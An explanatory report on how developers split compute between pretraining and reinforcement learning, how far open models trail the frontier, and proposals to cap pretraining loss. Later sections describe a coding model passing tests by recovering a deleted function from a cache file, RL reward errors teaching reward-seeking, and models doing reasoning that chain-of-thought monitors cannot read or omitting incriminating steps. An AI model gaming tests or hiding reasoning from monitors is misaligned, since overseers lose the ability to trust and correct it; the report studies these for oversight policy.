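RL added between 4 and 6 points to every model, so the differences between the finished models came mostly from earlier training. For a given model size, the benefits of pretraining levelled off at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, four to eight times the 20 that the Chinchilla work recommends. By that measure, the larger Olmo 3 model, with about 170 tokens per parameter, would gain little from more text of the same kind.

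When training on more tokens stops improving a model, more pretraining compute can still help if the developer uses it to train a larger model on enough text. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on 320 billion tokens did better than the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion, although both took the same pretraining compute. When both were trained on 160 billion tokens, the larger model did far better.

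RL also levelled off. Accuracy stopped improving after about 8 to 16 passes through 100,000 problems, and pass@16 began to fall after four passes. Qi and colleagues also divided a fixed set of 100,000 examples between SFT and RL. Giving SFT more of the examples improved results on mathematics similar to the training problems, but there was little further benefit above 70,000. On other kinds of reasoning, such as logic and predicting the output of code, the models did best with 10,000 examples for SFT and 90,000 for RL.

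For some developers, examples are scarcer than compute. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) estimates that training on one example costs between $0.00002 and $0.0003, while even a cheap machine-written label costs about $0.001. The upper training figure is for a method that learns from pairs of answers, and RL with long rollouts would cost far more per problem. The paper also calls the exact best ratio of SFT to RL data a poor target because it depends heavily on the task, model and method.

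The RL budget also has to be divided. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* compares larger models, more rollouts, more updates and better reward models at the same number of FLOP. The best choice depended on the budget and the type of reward, and a larger model left compute for fewer rollouts and updates.

### How much midtraining?

Midtraining takes a small part of the budget. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 100 billion to 500 billion tokens as typical, which would be 2% to 9% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Midtraining can still determine whether RL works, as OctoThinker showed with Llama. Zhang and colleagues found that the best balance between midtraining and RL depends on how hard the target problems are.

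Qi and colleagues found a similar dependence. Without midtraining on mathematics, RL could leave a model worse than SFT alone on some measures, and the gain from RL tended to grow with more midtraining. Accuracy after SFT rose from about 5% with 2 billion tokens of mathematical text to 12% with 32 billion, then levelled off. Repeating some general text also helped: a model midtrained on 42 billion mathematical and 8 billion general tokens scored 21.0% on a school mathematics test, compared with 19.3% for one midtrained on 50 billion mathematical tokens.

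### Starting RL before pretraining ends

A developer could also spread RL through training instead of saving it for the end. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) applied RL to versions of a 1-billion-parameter model saved during pretraining. RL on the version saved after only 4 billion tokens raised accuracy on GSM8K's school word problems from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL. Some runs on the earliest versions brought no improvement.

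RL worked less well on the harder competition problems of MATH. Bansal and colleagues tried using a model four times as large and, separately, pretraining on an extra 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning. The larger model scored higher before and after RL but gained no more from it than the smaller one, while the extra text made the gain much larger. The extra text added 20% to pretraining compute, compared with 300% for the larger model. The choice of pretraining data can therefore matter more for RL than the amount of pretraining compute.

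These experiments don't show the best time to switch from pretraining to RL, because Bansal and colleagues ran RL until it converged instead of fixing the total compute. The early versions may also have been weaker than they needed to be. Developers normally lower the learning rate, the size of each update, toward the end of pretraining, and a version saved partway through misses most of that reduction. Qi and colleagues found that a model whose full training run was 20 billion tokens solved 17.9% of the easiest MATH problems within 16 attempts, compared with 11.4% for a version saved after 20 billion tokens of a longer run.

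Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, removed the boundaries between the stages by mixing midtraining data into the last part of pretraining and continuing to use it during RL. They compared this with ordinary staged training at equal total compute, using a 124-million-parameter model and reasoning puzzles. Mixing gave higher accuracy at the smallest and largest budgets, and staged training did better in between. On puzzles larger than any in training, mixing was more accurate at almost every budget. However, they tried more mixed recipes than staged ones, which gave mixing more chances to produce a good result.

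On puzzles of familiar size, the best staged model was more accurate than any mixed model before RL, but the best mixed models overtook it after RL. A developer who tuned midtraining for the highest score before RL would have chosen the staged model and ended up with lower accuracy after RL.

Another approach is to use RL during pretraining, by having the model reason before it predicts the next token and rewarding reasoning that helps. *RLP* (2025) calculates that doing this on 170 million tokens of text took as much compute as ordinary training on about 6 billion, or 35 times as much per token. A small Qwen model's average score rose from 34% to 41%, but to be worth using, the method has to raise scores more than ordinary training on extra text would with the same compute.

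### The splits developers have disclosed

Earlier sections mostly give RL compute relative to pretraining compute. This section restates those figures as a share of the two combined, so they can be compared with the chess results.

| Model | RL's share | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 4% | Khatri and colleagues' estimate |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion | about 8% | measured GPU-hours, including preference tuning |
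| DeepSeek-V3.2 | more than 9% | DeepSeek's report, by cost |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 17% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok 4 | about 50% | chart in xAI's launch video |
| Composer 1.5 | more than 50% | Digital Applied's account, all post-training |

The splits vary too widely to show that developers agree on a best one, and they are measured in different units. RL's share of GPU-hours, for instance, overstates its share of FLOP. Developers may also have chosen their splits for practical reasons, such as a shortage of good RL problems or a competitor's release date.

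RL's share of compute also depends on how many models share a base. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining, then builds four reasoning models on the result with 20 units of RL each. RL accounts for 17% of the compute behind each model, but 44% of the developer's total (80 of 180 units). Cursor, by contrast, started from an existing base and only had to decide how much training to add.

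### When RL writes the next model's training data

Developers increasingly train new base models on text that RL-trained models wrote, such as the agent transcripts used in midtraining. RL compute used on one model can therefore benefit later models, but dividing a budget into stages assumes that it benefits only the model that receives it.

Song and colleagues' mathematics shows how close this is to RL itself. They use a version of RL whose update for a problem x is

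∇ log p(x) = the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over correct answers y,

where p(x) is the model's chance of solving the problem and π(y | x) is the probability it gives to an answer. The right-hand side is the update that ordinary next-token training would make on those correct answers. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the model trains on those two as if they were text from a book. The same formula works when a different model wrote the answers. A developer can therefore use a successful rollout once for RL, store it, and use it again to pretrain or midtrain a successor.

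Midtraining compute and RL compute then become hard to separate. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters has had 10²⁴ FLOP of RL and writes 100 billion tokens of solutions. Writing them takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and training a successor of the same size on them takes about 6 × 10²². A count of the successor's own training compute would include 6 × 10²² FLOP of midtraining and no RL, although 10²⁴ FLOP of RL had improved the model that wrote the solutions.

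Reusing RL rollouts to pretrain the next model also changes the best split. In the chess example, raising RL's share from 30% to 40% lowered performance by 0.3 points. If the additional rollouts lowered the next model's pretraining loss by just 0.005, that model would score about 1.8 points higher with the same amount of RL, according to the fitted curve. A developer planning several generations could therefore reasonably give RL a larger share of the budget than would be best for a single model.

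The benefit depends on what the rollouts contain. A checking program can remove wrong answers, but it can't restore correct methods the model no longer uses. If RL has narrowed the range of solutions, as it often did in the mathematics experiments, a successor trained mostly on those solutions could begin its own RL with less variety. Developers can limit this by saving rollouts from early in the RL run as well as the end, and by keeping plenty of human-written text in the training mixture.

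## Have developers with weaker base models reached the frontier through reinforcement learning?

No developer is publicly known to have reached the frontier in general ability by applying reinforcement learning to a weaker base model, though some have come close in mathematics and coding. To be a clear success, a model would have to match the best models of its day on tests unlike its training tasks, start from a base with clearly less pretraining than theirs, and not be trained on a stronger model's answers. The last condition matters because training on those answers, called distillation, lets a model benefit from another developer's stronger base.

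### RL and distillation in 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* directly compared RL and SFT on the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one version with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science, and another with SFT on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The last row of the table shows R1-Zero, which had a much larger base. LiveCodeBench is a set of recent programming problems.

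| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on Qwen2.5-32B | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation into Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| RL on DeepSeek-V3's base | 71.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% |

DeepSeek concluded that distillation was the better choice for small models, and that surpassing the best existing models might still require stronger base models and more RL.

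But Qwen2.5-32B could be trained to score higher than 47% on AIME. In March 2025, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size from the same family, which scored 79.5%, level with R1's 79.8%. Alibaba had applied RL after a "cold start", a round of SFT on reasoning examples, but did not say where those examples came from, so distillation may have helped. QwQ also scored about six points below R1 on GPQA-Diamond, which requires scientific knowledge as well as good methods.

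QwQ's base model was smaller than DeepSeek-V3 but took about as much compute to pretrain. At 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, training 32 billion parameters on the 18 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. QwQ therefore shows that a small model can match a large one in mathematics, but it does not show that RL made up for less pretraining compute.

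The French developer Mistral trained Magistral Medium, released in June 2025, without distilled reasoning traces. RL raised the starting model's score from 26.8% to 73.6% on AIME 2024 and from 59.6% to 70.8% on GPQA-Diamond. Those results were close to the original R1's, but DeepSeek's May update of R1 had already reached 91.4% on AIME 2024. Mistral did not disclose the model's size, so outsiders can't tell how weak its base was.

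Mistral also compared RL with distillation on a 24-billion-parameter model. RL alone reached 65.8% on AIME, SFT on Magistral Medium's reasoning reached 65.4%, and SFT followed by RL reached 70.7%. DeepSeek's result therefore does not always hold. Distillation helps less when the teacher is only moderately better than the student could become through RL.

### Larger bases for the open models of 2026

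The leading Chinese developers have scaled up pretraining as well as RL. Besides DeepSeek and Alibaba, they include Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu AI, which makes GLM. The table gives pretraining figures from the developers' own reports, with compute estimated in the same way as for QwQ.

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Pretraining tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
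| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3, April 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion) | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 1.04 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | 744 billion (40 billion) | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | over 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10²⁴ |

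DeepSeek nearly tripled its pretraining compute between V3 and V4. Moonshot released its next flagship, Kimi K3, in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, making it by far the largest open-weight model (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). These companies would have had less reason to pay for new base models if they had believed that RL could bring an old one to the frontier.

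It is uncertain how far behind these developers are in pretraining. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 10²⁵ FLOP, while most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶, according to Kaplan. DeepSeek's base model may therefore have had a tenth of the compute of some American rivals or nearly as much as others.

The developers say much less about how much RL they used. Nathan Lambert, a post-training researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, lists the training stages instead. After SFT, Zhipu gave GLM-5 three successive rounds of RL, for reasoning, agent work and general use, with distillation between stages to help the model keep the abilities it had already learned. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, the January 2026 successor to K2, with SFT on text, then RL on text and images together. DeepSeek-V3.2 is the only recent flagship with a published RL budget.

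### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI. It had earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for reasoning models, 8 points is almost seven months of progress, so the gap looks larger in points than in months.

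The two measures differ because the frontier moves in jumps. A lag in months counts the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score, and ignores how far the newest closed model has since moved ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests into one score. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51, the score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

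Public benchmarks may also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot train on. Part of that difference could come from companies misconfiguring the open models they host for private tests, which would lower the models' scores.

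The gap also depends on the task. In Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 beats Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in computer security at six to seven months as of October 2026. The same month, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro had excellent benchmark results but a mixed reaction from users, according to Lambert (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*.

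Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number doesn't show which abilities a model has caught up on. Those abilities matter more than the average for judging whether pretraining sets a ceiling. RL on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks would close the gap on those benchmarks first, and the difference between public and private test results is what we would expect if that had happened.

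None of this shows that a weak base model caused the remaining gap, because these developers have less compute for everything. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and the Chinese developer MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A company with a tenth of the budget will probably do less RL and fewer experiments as well as less pretraining, so it would fall behind even if RL had no ceiling.

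The leading developers are also scaling up RL. Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, says post-training became "the core lever of frontier model progress" within 18 months. A developer with a weaker base model that relies on RL to catch up therefore has to gain more from it than the leaders do.

### How much comes from distillation?

If Chinese developers had trained heavily on answers from Claude or GPT models, their results would be weak evidence about RL. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and outsiders cannot check its records.

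In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberately copying another company's models but acknowledged that the web pages used to pretrain V3 included many answers generated by OpenAI's models. A developer can therefore train on the output of a rival's model without ever querying that model.

Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distillation is far from the main cause of Chinese progress, and that cutting off access to American models would not stop that progress. Beren accepts that text from frontier models gives a new model a "fantastic" start in reasoning, especially when developers add it early in midtraining.

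If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, they would total 80 billion tokens, or 0.25% of the text used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4. That is too little to supply most of a model's knowledge. But DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to make Qwen2.5-32B much better at reasoning, and Gandhi and colleagues used far less data to change how Llama responded to RL. So distillation could have given these models the habits that made their RL work, even if it supplied little of their knowledge.

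We also cannot tell from the lag of a few months whether a developer depended on distillation. A student model has to come after its teacher, so a developer that used distillation would always be somewhat behind, but a developer working independently with less compute would be behind too.

In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert points out that the best open models can now serve as teachers, so developers no longer need to distill from Claude or GPT. This makes the confound harder to trace, because a model distilled from Kimi K3 was not trained on text taken directly from a closed model, but K3 itself may have been. Distillation is also standard practice inside every lab. According to bayesiansapien's summary of *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Lambert objects that the phrase "distillation attacks" confuses this normal technique with breaking a provider's rules.

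Whether distillation explains the gap was also a main topic of *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026), a September 2026 interview with Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team. Denain suggests that lab staff may see early signs of progress that outsiders don't, such as large efficiency gains in pretraining. To predict the finished model, they would still need some intuition about how different teams' gains combine. Outsiders comparing Chinese and American labs have to separate those gains without seeing any of them.

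### Cursor's test with heavy RL

Cursor comes closest to a real test, because it applied large amounts of RL to bases that other companies had pretrained. According to *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Cursor trained Composer 1.5 on the same base as Composer 1 with 20 times as much RL. For Composer 2, in March 2026, it switched to Kimi K2.5, continued pretraining it on mostly code, and then applied RL. Cursor measured all the scores with its own software, except Claude's Terminal-Bench score, which comes from the official leaderboard.

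| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0% | 56.9% | 40.0% |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 75.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% | 66.5% |

In coding, further training has brought an open model roughly level with the frontier. Composer 2 scored between two frontier models on CursorBench, although the model it started from scored more than 20 points below both. Cursor says Composer 2 is probably smaller than closed models of similar ability.

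Composer 2 improved most on CursorBench, the test closest to its training tasks. CursorBench consists of real requests from Cursor's engineers, and Composer trained in the same software those engineers use. Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than K2.5 on CursorBench, but about 9 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual. The 9-point gain may be overstated, since Moonshot reported 73.0% for K2.5 in its own set-up, almost the same as Composer 2's score. OpenAI reported 75.1% for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, well above any Terminal-Bench score in the table.

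RL also did not produce all of Composer 2's gains. According to TBPN Digest's *Cursor's Composer 2 model revealed to be Kimi K2 with reinforcement learning* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson put the company's own training at three quarters of the compute behind the model. Some of that compute went to continued pretraining, which had also improved results after RL in Cursor's Qwen experiment.

The earlier models' scores may explain why Cursor did not keep adding RL to the old base. Between those two models, RL increased 20-fold and the CursorBench score rose 6.2 points, or about 4.8 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the 17-point gain from Composer 1.5 to Composer 2 would have taken almost 4,000 times as much RL. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and better tasks or methods could have made RL more efficient. Still, a new base with further pretraining was evidently an easier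 way to achieve that gain.

RL on the new base had not reached its limit either. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi checkpoint, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the model began to solve most of its training problems, so the company selected and created harder ones during the run. In one method, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the original tests check the result. The newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

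As the tasks got harder, the model sometimes found ways to pass the tests without doing the work. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. A developer that depends on RL needs checkers that still catch such shortcuts as the model improves, and inadequate checkers can limit progress regardless of how good the base model is.

### What Cursor, xAI and Meta did next

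When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI. The new model would use ten times as much total compute. Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the model has more than 1.5 trillion parameters and no longer depends on Kimi. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) cited access to more computing power as a reason it could build stronger models.

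Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, called scale the only lasting advantage at this stage, according to 机器之心's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026). He also expected Anthropic to keep improving its largest model, Mythos, for another year or two just by adding RL. On this view, a larger base is valuable partly because RL can improve it further. Truell had an incentive to praise scale, having just gained access to over 100,000 chips, but Cursor had also made the expensive decision to pretrain, and it had more experience than most companies with heavy RL on a borrowed base.

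xAI had tried the other approach a year earlier, when it made Grok 4 by applying very heavy RL to the base of Grok 3. By one estimate from ECI scores, this brought the company within a month of the frontier in July 2025. But Grok 3 had been one of the largest pretraining runs known at the time, so xAI was not starting from a weak base. It later fell behind again.

SpaceXAI then launched Grok 4.5, as Moon (2026) reported in July 2026 in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. Grok 4.6 followed five weeks later. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), it had longer supplemental training than Grok 4.5, which included text written by models, followed by SFT and RL on a wide range of agent tasks.

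| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 56 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| CursorBench 3.2 | 66.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 54% | 65.9% | 73% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 15.7% | 26% | 34.6% | 34.1% |

Grok 4.6 matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the combined index but scored well below it on two tests of long software tasks. Its large gains over Grok 4.5 show how much midtraining, SFT and RL can add in a short time, but they do not show that RL can replace pretraining, because SpaceXAI had one of the world's largest chip clusters and no reason to start from a weak base.

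Meta's recovery also began with pretraining. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025, the company rebuilt its methods, and *Introducing Muse Spark* reports that the new pretraining recipe needs less than a tenth of the compute to match Llama 4 Maverick. Meta then added RL, and used more of it for Muse Spark 1.2. Cursor, SpaceXAI and Meta could each have relied entirely on more RL on an existing base, but all three chose to pretrain a new model.

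### Narrow domains and general ability

A developer can get close to the frontier in a narrow domain with a borrowed or smaller base. QwQ matched R1 in mathematics, and Composer 2 matched frontier models on its makers' own coding test. These cases weaken the claim that pretraining sets a practical ceiling in fields with plenty of problems and reliable checkers. They don't refute it, because distillation may have helped both models, directly or through the base, and Composer 2 also had continued pretraining.

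A Cursor researcher explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model's parameters can hold only so much, so devoting them all to software engineering makes the model better at that task and cheaper to run. A general-purpose model doesn't have this advantage, because it also needs knowledge of subjects such as medicine, law and history, which coding rewards won't supply.

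For general ability, no known case meets all three conditions. The open models have stayed months behind despite larger base models, more RL and probably some distillation, and Grok 4.6 approached the frontier only with frontier-scale resources. Ivanov found that about half of open models' progress came without better base models, which suggests that post-training can narrow the gap, but the leading developers can use the same methods.

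This failure to reach the frontier is only weak evidence for a ceiling, since no developer with a clearly weaker base is known to have matched the leaders' spending on RL across many subjects. Cursor spent heavily but trained only for coding. Mistral trained without reasoning distilled from other models, but on a much smaller scale. A fairer test would give an open base such as Kimi K2.5 as much RL as a frontier model gets, on equally varied tasks and without a stronger teacher. Companies that can afford that much RL can usually also afford to pretrain a better base, so they have little commercial reason to try it.

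## What would a limit on pretraining miss?

If the base model limits what a finished model can do, a limit on pretraining would be a simple way to slow AI development. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures partly to argue for one. Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Further limits and milestones would follow.

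机器之心 lists several advantages of using loss for this purpose. Loss sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't max out as benchmarks do. It may also be an early sign of abilities that nobody is testing for yet. Developers can measure it before RL begins, whereas they can score the finished model only once they have it and can use it internally.

Developers would first need a common scale for loss. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a passage into 1,000 tokens and another cuts it into 1,300, and both models have a total loss of 760 on it. Their losses per token would be 0.76 and 0.58, so a rule against going below 0.70 would stop only the second model, although the two predict the passage equally well. Dividing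 the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment is easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan agrees that developers should pace their work and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. The most basic is that loss does not reflect gains from RL. Any loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

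Developers could also easily make the loss look worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, and letting the format of the test text become different from that of the training text. None of these changes has to weaken the model after RL. Suppose a developer altered a model so that it gave every correct next token 5% less probability. The loss would rise by about 0.05, which is four months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate. The model's most likely token would almost always stay the same, and later training could undo the change.

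Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is still harder to game than most plausible alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages its results on a known test set. Kaplan replies that customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer can raise it without losing revenue, whereas lowering a capability score would require selling a worse product or lying. This slightly overstates the difference, because a capability score also depends on how long the model may reason and which tools it has. A developer could lower the score by testing the model in a weaker set-up than customers use.

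Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers toward smaller base models with very heavy RL. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the cap wouldn't apply. Song and colleagues' analysis of RL showed that the two kinds of training are similar enough for this to work.

Kaplan thinks this route carries more risk of misaligned behavior, which departs from what people intended. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in one environment's reward can teach a model to seek reward instead of doing the task. Faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also gives misalignment scores, where lower is better, from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time.

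| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger bases behaved better, which fits Kaplan's view that they generalise better from alignment training. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. All four models had RL, but the comparison leaves out the most relevant case, in which a developer adds more RL to the same base. Anthropic could test this by auditing one model at several points during a long RL run.

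### How much would a cap slow progress?

Ivanov estimates that about half of open-weight models' progress did not depend on better base models. If the same were true of all models, a cap on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. At the open-weight frontier's recent rate, a ten-point rise in the ECI takes about nine months. Under the cap, it would take about 17 months, or 12 to 26 months across the estimate's 95% interval. Ivanov says that halving the speed might even be the right amount.

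The estimate may not apply to closed models under a cap, because it comes from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, developers would move researchers and compute to RL, better fine-tuning data and longer reasoning, which could make progress at constant loss faster than Ivanov estimated.

Other effects would make the cap stronger. If every leading developer stopped at the same loss, the closed models that serve as teachers for open ones would also improve more slowly. The gains might also shrink with time. Ivanov's models span only 18 months, and if the practical ceiling claim is right, gains from RL on a fixed base will eventually level off. A cap might therefore have little effect in its first year but much more by its third.

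Developers would also keep learning how to pretrain better models while the cap held. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that this algorithmic progress could cause a sudden jump in capabilities if the limit were lifted or the new methods were stolen. Stein-Perlman would rather limit compute or, failing that, delay deployment.

### Reasoning that leaves no written trace

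One argument for a loss limit holds even if loss tracks overall ability poorly. Monitors can read a model's written reasoning, but not the reasoning it does inside its network. A monitor may catch a plan to sabotage a program if the model has to write it out, but has only the model's actions to go on if the model can work out the plan internally.

In a post of 5 December 2026, draganover collects evidence that models with lower base-model perplexity can reliably do more work without written reasoning. Better pretraining therefore makes models harder to monitor, even if their behavior in audits improves. draganover asks all frontier developers to publish how long a task their models can complete without a chain of thought, alongside their losses, as OpenAI has done.

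On this view, a limit on loss would restrain the abilities that are hardest to oversee. A limit on the ECI could not single them out, because the index scores an answer the same whether it took 50,000 tokens of readable reasoning or none. Loss ignores RL, which is Kaplan's main complaint, but that would then matter less, since much of what RL added to models such as o1 and o3 appeared in written reasoning.

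But RL can also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI examined both stages in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki helped supervise. Lower perplexity and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without a chain of thought. RL and training on model-written data could increase "controllability", a model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning, which could let it leave out incriminating steps. The study describes both abilities as imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, and concludes that monitoring through written reasoning will get harder as models become more intelligent.

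Kaplan accepts the finding about unwritten reasoning and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its chain of thought on request better than earlier Claude models did. The reply is that monitors are language models too, so better pretraining also makes them better at catching misbehavior. That helps when the evidence is in a model's actions, such as a suspicious change to a file, but no monitor can read a thought that was never written. The disagreement is therefore about whether pretraining or RL harms oversight more for the same gain in ability. Settling it would require using the same monitors on models of equal ability, one that gained its ability mostly through pretraining and another mostly through RL.

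### What to measure besides loss

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, but would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work within the companies, with access similar to employees', and could test models before release. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Kaplan also supports Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's proposal that developers wait for a period after training a new frontier model before using it to develop more capable AI. The wait would apply however developers divided training between pretraining and RL, so they could not avoid it by shifting effort to RL.

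Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measures of this kind, including the share of research that AI performs and how the company allocates its compute. With regular figures on compute, outsiders could see whether a developer was responding to a pretraining cap by expanding RL.

On 30 November, Amodei nevertheless announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and work on security and alignment instead. Such a delay is easy to define because pretraining has a clear starting date, but it does not by itself stop Anthropic from doing more RL on its existing models.

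Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting all the compute that a company uses to improve AI capabilities. A company could not escape this limit by moving work from one stage of training to another. Deciding what to include is difficult because safety research and product development can also make models more capable. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress.

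### How existing laws count compute

Several laws already use training compute to decide which models need extra safety measures, and they include compute used after pretraining. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about risks, which government bodies can then check.

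The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the Act's recitals, this total includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. RL fits that description, and including it can decide whether a model passes the threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. If its RL compute was at least 10% of its pretraining compute, as it was for V3.2, the total would be at least about 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

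The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also cover companies that build on another company's base model. As a rule of thumb, a company becomes the provider of a new model if its own training uses more than a third of the compute used for the original. Cursor said it contributed three quarters of the compute behind Composer 2, which is three times the original model's compute and so far above that threshold. A rule based only on who did the pretraining would have left all the responsibility with Moonshot, which pretrained the base model.

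Counting every FLOP equally still gives RL little weight, even when a small amount of RL compute brings large gains. Epoch AI estimates that the RL for DeepSeek-R1 added only about 20% to the compute used for its base model, yet R1 scored seven points higher on the ECI than the original V3. Distillation is even harder to count, because a successor trained on an RL model's solutions can benefit from the RL without repeating it. SB 53 does not mention the compute used to train the model that wrote those solutions when it describes what goes into its total.

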